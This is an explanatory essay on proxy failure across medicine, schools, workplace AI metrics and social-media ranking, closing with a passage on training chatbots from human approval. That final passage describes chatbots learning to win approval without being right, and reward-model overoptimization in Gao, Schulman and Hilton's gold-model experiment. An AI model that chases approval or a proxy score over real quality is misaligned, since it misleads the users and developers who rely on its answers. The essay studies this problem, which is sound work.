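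The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and counted both extra heartbeats and deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 took one of the drugs and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

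The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Patients on the drugs had arrhythmias about as often as patients on the placebo, but theirs were more often fatal. Researchers stopped CAST II, the follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, in 1992 because more of the patients taking it had died.

This was an example of causal Goodhart. Extra beats had been a sign of danger in untreated patients, but the drugs removed the beats without removing that danger, and added a new danger. However, CAST tested particular drugs in people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended its result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A measure that fails for one treatment and group of patients may still work for another.

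### What a valid surrogate requires

Medical researchers call a measure that replaces the real outcome in a trial a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for surrogates. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment should not improve our prediction of their outcome. In symbols, P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S), where A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome.

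A hypothetical trial shows why a correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough. Among patients on the placebo, 2% of those with few extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 10% of those with frequent extra heartbeats. The drug raises the share of patients with few extra heartbeats from 20% to 80%.

| Group | Share with few extra beats | Deaths among those with few | Deaths among those with frequent | All deaths |
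|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Drug, if Prentice's condition holds | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Drug that also provokes fatal rhythms | 80% | 9% | 17% | 10.6% |

In every row, patients with few extra beats are much less likely to die, so checking the correlation within any group would not reveal that the drug in the last row kills people. Prentice's condition fails for that drug because a patient with few extra beats has a 2% chance of dying on the placebo and a 9% chance on the drug.

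*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition has two parts. First, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, which was not true of the drug in the last row. Second, no unmeasured factor can influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Scarring in the heart, for example, might cause both extra beats and deaths. A drug that stopped the beats but left the scars would then save nobody, even if it had no side effects. When a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, as in CAST, statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox*.

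Checking Prentice's condition directly requires a trial that records the real outcome, which is what the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. For a new drug, researchers therefore have to rely partly on what they know about how it works.

### Combining several early outcomes

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed combining many early outcomes into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome. Including more early outcomes makes it more plausible that the treatment's whole effect passes through them.

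Suppose a government wants to know whether a job-training scheme will raise employment over the next eight years. Older records show that people who had a job after one year worked for 60% of the following eight years, while those without a job worked for 30%. In a randomised trial, the scheme raises the share of people with a job after one year from 40% to 50%. The predicted long-term employment rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42% without the scheme and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45% with it, so the estimated effect is three percentage points. A real index would use many more early outcomes, such as earnings and hours in each quarter, and facts about people from before the scheme.

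*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that the trial compares like with like, which randomisation ensures. The second is Prentice's condition. It would fail if the scheme pushed people into jobs that soon ended, because those with a job after one year would then do worse than the older records predict. The third, comparability, is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older records as in the trial. Records from an economic boom might break this assumption.

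*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual long-term revenue. The study also used the index to choose whom to treat, and compared the result with rules based directly on revenue from the first one to six months. Those simpler rules did not detectably beat the status quo. Early revenue was informative only after its relationship to later revenue had been estimated.

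Companies are often less careful about this step. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that people also use the term "surrogate index" for any combination of short-run effects that they treat as an estimate of the long-run effect. The simplest version, an "autosurrogate", estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a constant. For example, if a change raises sales by 2% in its first week, a company might assume that the change will raise sales by 1% over a year. This works only if early effects fade at about the same rate for every change the company makes. A misleading discount and a real improvement to the product would get the same forecast if they raised first-week sales by the same amount.

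### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one that was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients. It gave each patient a risk score, which the researchers compared with signs of uncontrolled illness in the patient's records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

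The algorithm was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Someone who has trouble getting care costs less than an equally ill person who gets it easily, and Black patients had less access to care. A patient with badly controlled diabetes who misses appointments because the clinic is two buses away may therefore look healthier than one who attends every month. This happened without anyone gaming the score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the spending itself was unequal.

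Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Such a large change is possible because a small bias in the scores can strongly affect who clears a high threshold. For example, two equally ill groups might have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that one group's scores are 0.3 standard deviations too low. A cutoff that admits 3% of the first group would then admit only about 1.5% of the second, even though a random member of the second group would outscore a random member of the first about 42% of the time.

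The remedy is to change the label, the quantity that the algorithm learns to predict, from spending to measures of illness. The algorithm would then no longer treat low spending as good health. It could still have some of the same bias, because a person who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis on record. Developers would do better to use signs of illness that depend as little as possible on how often someone has had care.

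### Gains on two tests

The proxy is easier to check in schools than in hospitals, because American pupils take two kinds of test in the same subjects. States use their own tests to judge schools and sometimes to reward or punish them. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders' reading gains on the state test and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) between 1994 and 1998. On the state test, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations across racial and ethnic groups. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15, and pupils across the country were improving too.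 The state test also showed Black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils, but NAEP did not.

Pupils in Texas probably did learn to read better, so the state test did not fail as a proxy, but less than half of the gain on it appeared on NAEP. The gap may be partly because the two tests measured somewhat different skills. But it was also easy to prepare pupils narrowly for the state test, because Texas published the questions each year and set very similar ones the next, and teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Teachers said they spent a lot of class time on preparation, which left less time for other subjects, much as the multitask model predicts. Results in mathematics were more encouraging. Fourth-graders' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, though their scores on the state test rose even more.

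Kentucky had a similar dispute. Daniel Koretz, who led much of the research on inflated scores, sat on a panel that the state legislature commissioned to study the state's test. The panel found that the gains were exaggerated, and Kentucky's education commissioner took "strong exception" to this (Education Week, 1995). Teachers' accounts supported the panel. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to familiarity with the test and practice for it than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

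The national test also has flaws. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, a statistically significant gain. But NCES, the federal agency that runs NAEP, records that the share of pupils excluded because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the newly excluded pupils would have scored badly, leaving them out raised the average. An analyst estimated the size of this effect using their results on the Kentucky state test, the measure that NAEP was being used to check.

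reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, made the comparison across the country, using tests from 2009 to 2024. In an average two-year period, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. In Texas, the gap for reading had been roughly two to four times as large. Still, a gap of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25 over a decade if a state never changed its test. Klein and colleagues mention a gain of about that size in third-grade reading from putting pupils in small classes.

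State scores can still improve estimates of how much pupils have learned. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, so its two-year trends are noisy, with a reliability of 0.49. State tests cover nearly all pupils. reardon and colleagues subtracted the average inflation from each state's trend and shrank the result towards the average. They found that the corrected trend can sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own sample does. The running club's fitness forecast used the same kind of correction. The method works only if NAEP remains free of pressure, because without NAEP nobody would know how much inflation to subtract.

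*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that lax security causes the inflation, whatever the stakes, and that the studies blaming high stakes left out important variables. The Texas results fit either explanation, because the test there had high stakes and teachers supervised their own pupils. A state could test the two explanations by keeping the stakes high while bringing in outside supervisors and unfamiliar questions. Lax security would be the better explanation if the inflation then disappeared, whereas Campbell's law would predict that some remains.

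### Tokens, code and finished software

In 2026 some technology companies began ranking employees by their use of tokens, the fragments of text that AI providers usually charge for. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on leaderboards. *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*, a Decoder article citing the Financial Times, reports that staff used an internal tool to run unnecessary tasks and raise their totals. Amazon officially left the numbers out of performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them.

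The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* describes an OpenAI engineer who used 210 billion tokens in a week. A start-up founder quoted in the article estimated that one AI agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, the engineer's total would take about 300 agents, and no engineer could read more than a tiny part of their output.

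Whether this was foolish depends on what the companies wanted. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, defended the practice because she thought the important thing was for employees to embrace AI (Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*). Token counts may be a reasonable measure of that at first, since someone who uses no tokens is not using AI. But they are a poor measure of useful work, and every token spent on an unnecessary task costs the employer money. By June, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

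Leaderboards can't show whether heavy users produce more. The closest evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public record. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write code alongside the developer.

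| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues report in their abstract a total increase of 180% in commits and 30% in releases, but only the commit figure includes agents that work unsupervised. The study did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, the total increase in commits is 140%, still more than four times the increase in releases.

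Gaming does not explain this gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code a stage receives and the human effort it needs. An elasticity of zero would mean that each extra unit of code was useless without extra effort to match it, so 0.25 means that code is a poor replacement for effort. If effort stays fixed, their estimates imply that multiplying the input to a stage by x multiplies its output by

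(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the 51% that Demirer and colleagues observed. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. Agents exceeded this limit because they also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages. They describe the model as highly stylised, so its numbers are only suggestive.

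A company that rewarded commits would overestimate the benefit of AI even if every developer were honest. Tokens are an even worse measure, because they are an input to writing code, and a developer can use them without producing any code.

Releases aren't the final outcome either, since people may not want the software. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

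## Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies can survey their users every day, so they can check their proxy far more often than a school or hospital can. Most still rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), most platforms get the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, so they need people to see and click on as many adverts as possible.

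### How a feed turns predictions into an order

When someone opens a feed, the platform predicts how likely that person is to take various actions on each available post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the post with the highest total first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

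Suppose a platform uses three actions, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for lingering:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Long article on pensions | 4% | 1% | 10% | 0.64 |

The insult comes first because it attracts replies, and the formula counts a furious reply as much as a kind one. If the platform cuts the weight on replies to 2, the article comes first with 0.56, ahead of the insult with 0.42 and the photo with 0.39. The predictions haven't changed, so the order depends heavily on which weights the platform chooses.

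*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms choose the weights in their ranking formulas, which often have hundreds of terms. It draws on public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants, many of them from seven large platforms. Platforms would like to know which weights keep users coming back for years, but testing every combination would take too many long experiments. They usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks.

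The order in which a platform shows posts also affects the engagement it records. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts rotated through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing to read it by about 40%. If 30% of people would choose it at the top, only about 20% would choose it lower down. People rated its quality, relevance and trustworthiness about the same wherever it appeared, and they rarely said that position had influenced them. A platform that treats every click as a sign of interest will therefore overrate whatever it has already put at the top, much as OkCupid's match scores helped to produce the conversations that seemed to confirm them.

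### An audit of Twitter

Testing whether engagement ranking gives people what they want requires separating the algorithm's choices from the user's. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. Milli and colleagues therefore compared the ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person first with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance so that they could not pick out favourable results afterwards.

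Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected both timelines and hid the page while it did so. Some took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines. Participants then saw the tweets in random order, rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its slant, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

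The table shows how the algorithm's timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
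| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |

These standard deviations measure how much users' average ratings vary, so the differences are smaller in everyday terms than they may sound. Hostile tweets made up about 8.5% of the chronological timeline and 11.6% of the algorithm's, or roughly one extra hostile tweet in every 32. Someone who reads hundreds of tweets a week would still see many more hostile tweets over a year.

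Twitter's algorithm made readers feel more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its changes partly by whether people return.

For the question about whether people wanted to see such tweets, a "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The average ratings were:

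| | Chronological | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological timeline's. They rated political tweets in the chronological timeline about as highly as other tweets, so the drop wasn't due to a general dislike of politics. It was equivalent to about six in every hundred political tweets going from "yes" to "indifferent", which is too small to mean that participants rejected the algorithm's political tweets.

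Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Together, the two results look like proxy failure for political tweets, if we treat users' ratings as the true quantity, but not for the feed as a whole, where the average rating rose a little. Users' ratings are also only a proxy for what is good for them, and averaging ratings of single tweets can miss the effect of reading them all in a row.

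The audit has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They also answered questions about some twenty tweets instead of scrolling. The algorithm had some influence on the chronological timeline too, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. This could make the measured differences too small.

### What changed when stated preferences set the order

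Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. This analysis was exploratory, and they had not registered it in advance.

The improvement was rather one-sided. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from people seeing fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility fell because they saw fewer attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If a Democrat answers "no" to a Republican's tweet mocking Democrats and "yes" to a Democrat's tweet mocking Republicans, ranking by those answers removes only the Republican's tweet. Participants did not feel significantly different about the two sides than they did after the algorithm's timeline.

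Other research suggests that this cost may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and others, which defined groups by race or religion and found that engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race or religion partly without thinking, but still favour their own party when they do think about it.

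Changing how ties were broken also helped. With three possible answers and an average near 0.5, many tweets tied at "yes", so the tie-breaking rule decided much of the timeline. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility, without giving people more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of which the algorithm had picked, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. A platform could choose from thousands of posts.

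### Feeds that young adults built

People may make different choices when they design a whole feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a survey, participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage more with such posts.

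In an interview, each participant chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for them from 15 Facebook posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives the top of a ranking more weight than the bottom. The participants' feeds were 0.67 standard deviations less similar to the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds were. This suggests that participants tended to put near the top what the engagement feed had put lower down, rather than just ignoring popularity.

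The comparison favoured this result in several ways. The 15 posts deliberately set conspiracy theories and fierce partisanship against fact-checks and science, so anyone who cared about accuracy would move away from the engagement feed. That feed also used the reactions of Facebook users overall and ignored the fictional person's tastes, which a real platform would take into account. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour. To count as showing a gap, someone had to engage with a low-quality type of post and then give that type one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is weak evidence of rejection.

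Unlike the timelines based on ratings in the Twitter audit, these feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement feed did. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN next to each other. The difference may be because participants were choosing news for somebody else, and may have prescribed a balance they wouldn't choose for themselves. Two of the 20 tried to keep the reader on the site, as a company would. Another two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement feed.

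### What engagement ranking does well

Platforms have a serious reply, which is that people leave feeds that aren't ranked by engagement. Several companies told the workshop that users they had kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public figures. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling. In 2020 tests, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a chronological group that began in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

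*Retention*, or whether people keep coming back, is better evidence of value than time spent. A user who stays an extra half hour may be failing to stop, but opening the app the next morning is a fresh decision. In the two-selves model, a user who expects to be worse off never opens it. However, the public figures above measure time and posts seen, and the evidence on retention comes mostly from what companies said at the workshop. The experiments also compared a chronological feed with the full normal ranking, including its quality filters, so they don't show how much of the loss was due to engagement predictions.

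A chronological feed isn't necessarily better. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking had filtered out some of them.

Stated preferences also have problems. Few people express them unless a platform asks, and on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users use the controls over ranking. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, only 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The default made such a difference that neither figure can be a simple measure of what people want.

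Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants often got different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get people to use the lower end of a five-point scale when asking whether a post was "worth your time", because that is a low bar. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly served to justify a decision the company already favoured.

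A platform can ask users about only a tiny share of posts, so it has to predict their answers for the rest. One company said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers, roughly as weak as the predictions of personal values from browsing records. A feed ranked by "what users say they want" would therefore depend mostly on a model's poor predictions of what they would say.

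### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Even retention can mislead if people stay only because everyone else does. Suppose an app takes up so much of a student's time that she is £5 a month worse off than if it had never existed. If she quits alone, she misses jokes and invitations and is £20 a month worse off than if it had never existed, so she keeps using it, and someone would have to pay her £15 a month to stop. An economist would normally conclude that the app is worth £15 a month to her, even though she would pay up to £5 a month for it to disappear.

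*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for this situation with TikTok and Instagram. The researchers ran experiments in which college students' answers had financial consequences, so exaggerating could cost them money. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform while others do, the total became negative. In an earlier version, they wrote that "large shares of active users" would prefer each platform not to exist.

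The student in the example has no trouble with self-control. She might enjoy nearly every video and say so in a survey, so neither asking about individual posts nor improving the ranking formula would uncover the problem. Finding it requires asking her about the platform as a whole and what she would want if others left too. The result may be weaker among older users, since college students may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing. The result also concerns the platforms' existence, and does not show that engagement ranking is why people want them gone.

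### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to get closer to what it thought users valued by changing which kinds of engagement it optimised for. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts that led to conversations, especially among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to find that time more valuable. The company called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

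Cunningham and colleagues summarise Facebook's internal documents on the effects of the new ranking. In a 2018 test against users who had kept the old ranking, it increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A 2019 document reports that even with large samples, the effects were barely significant or not significant on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to the user, which was close to the purpose of the change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

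Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" measure may not have captured what its name described. Counting comments shows that people are interacting but not whether the interaction means anything to them, and a family quarrel produces plenty of comments. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predictions of whether someone would comment on or share a political post to decide whether to promote it.

These tests could have missed both benefits and harms. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because comments now bring it more readers, users who kept the old ranking see those headlines too, so comparing them with users who got the new ranking cannot detect the change. Changes in ranking also seldom move broad measures such as well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months, and effects that small are easy to miss.

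### Adding quality signals and surveys

Most platforms already combine engagement with other signals. One kind is a quality score, which rates a post without regard to who is viewing it, for example by how likely it is to be spam or clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues give three cases in which the early results pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked videos by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
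| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |

A company that judged these changes by a two-week experiment would probably have got all three wrong. Short-run engagement is a surrogate for long-run engagement, and it fails in the same way as first-week sales from a misleading discount. However, companies or leaked documents happened to reveal these cases, and Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work for platforms, believe that quality signals have a lot of unrealised potential. Cases in which a quality score drove users away may be less likely to become public.

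A different quality signal is the variety of people who like a post. In 2020 Facebook found that comments popular with people of differing politics had less bullying and more helpful and respectful language than those popular with only one side. Twitter used a similar idea to choose which notes to attach to misleading tweets.

Using surveys to rank posts has also had measurable effects. When Facebook ranked political posts by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. In another test, Facebook predicted which posts people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the cross that hides a post. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham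 and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build ranking algorithms, so independent researchers could test a redesigned feed there. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady led around the 2024 American election. His team randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The last of these showed fewer posts from people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

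Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Users of the diversified feed saw less toxic content than those on the engagement feed and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit that the ranking itself matters, since people used the feeds for two months. It also suggests that a platform can reduce outrage without becoming less pleasant to use. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of those on larger platforms. That feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other feeds, so the experiment can't show whether a company that switched to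 the diversified feed would lose engagement or users over several years.

### Letting users choose the values

A more ambitious proposal is to ask people which values they want their feed to express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model score posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in a recent version of Schwartz's theory. Each user gives every value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores, as an ordinary feed does with predicted clicks.

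Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick family might score 6 for caring and 0 for wealth, for a total of 6. A post about a man who got rich and paid off his parents' mortgage might score 4 for caring and 5 for wealth, for a total of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The first post would rank higher even if far more people would click on the second.

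The model's scores were reasonably good. On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, they differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed from X (formerly Twitter) side by side. One used X's ranking, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had scored highly on a questionnaire. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 90% for caring, but only 47% for a value about not upsetting other people.

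In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who changed several. Someone with clear views on a dozen values may therefore be unable to recognise a feed that reflects all of them. Among those who could move every slider, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire scores. The two are related, but people may also want things in a feed that aren't their guiding principles in life, as when someone who puts family duty first comes to X for jokes.

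The new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, so the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The evidence is weak, because an alphabetical order would probably agree with X's about half the time too. X had also already selected all the posts, which tends to weaken a correlation, as it did among the running club's recruits.

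Nobody in these experiments used a value-based feed for weeks, so the results don't show whether people would be more satisfied with one or keep using it. The people who wrote the posts also had no reason to try to score well with the model. If a platform adopted the system, expressing a popular value would become a way to reach more readers, and adverts that talk about caring might soon compete with ordinary posts, such as those about a neighbour's cooking.

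## User approval as a training signal for AI systems

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people approve of. The approval comes from paid annotators or from users, for example when they click a thumbs-up button. Because a chatbot writes its own answers, it can learn to write whatever wins approval. A social media feed that optimises for replies can promote insults, but only ones that other people have already written.

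### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread didn't rise. The chatbot writes two answers, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any single answer a score. It learns scores whose differences predict the annotators' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

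Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

The chatbot then answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

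The annotator's choice is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's score, which is used in training, is a proxy for the annotator's choice. An annotator in a hurry may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model may also give a high score to an answer that no annotator would have liked.

### The gold-model experiment

To measure how far scores differ from human judgements, researchers need people to judge many answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies.

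As a chatbot optimised for a proxy's score, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

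Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast the gains erode. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the curve for any n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
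| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

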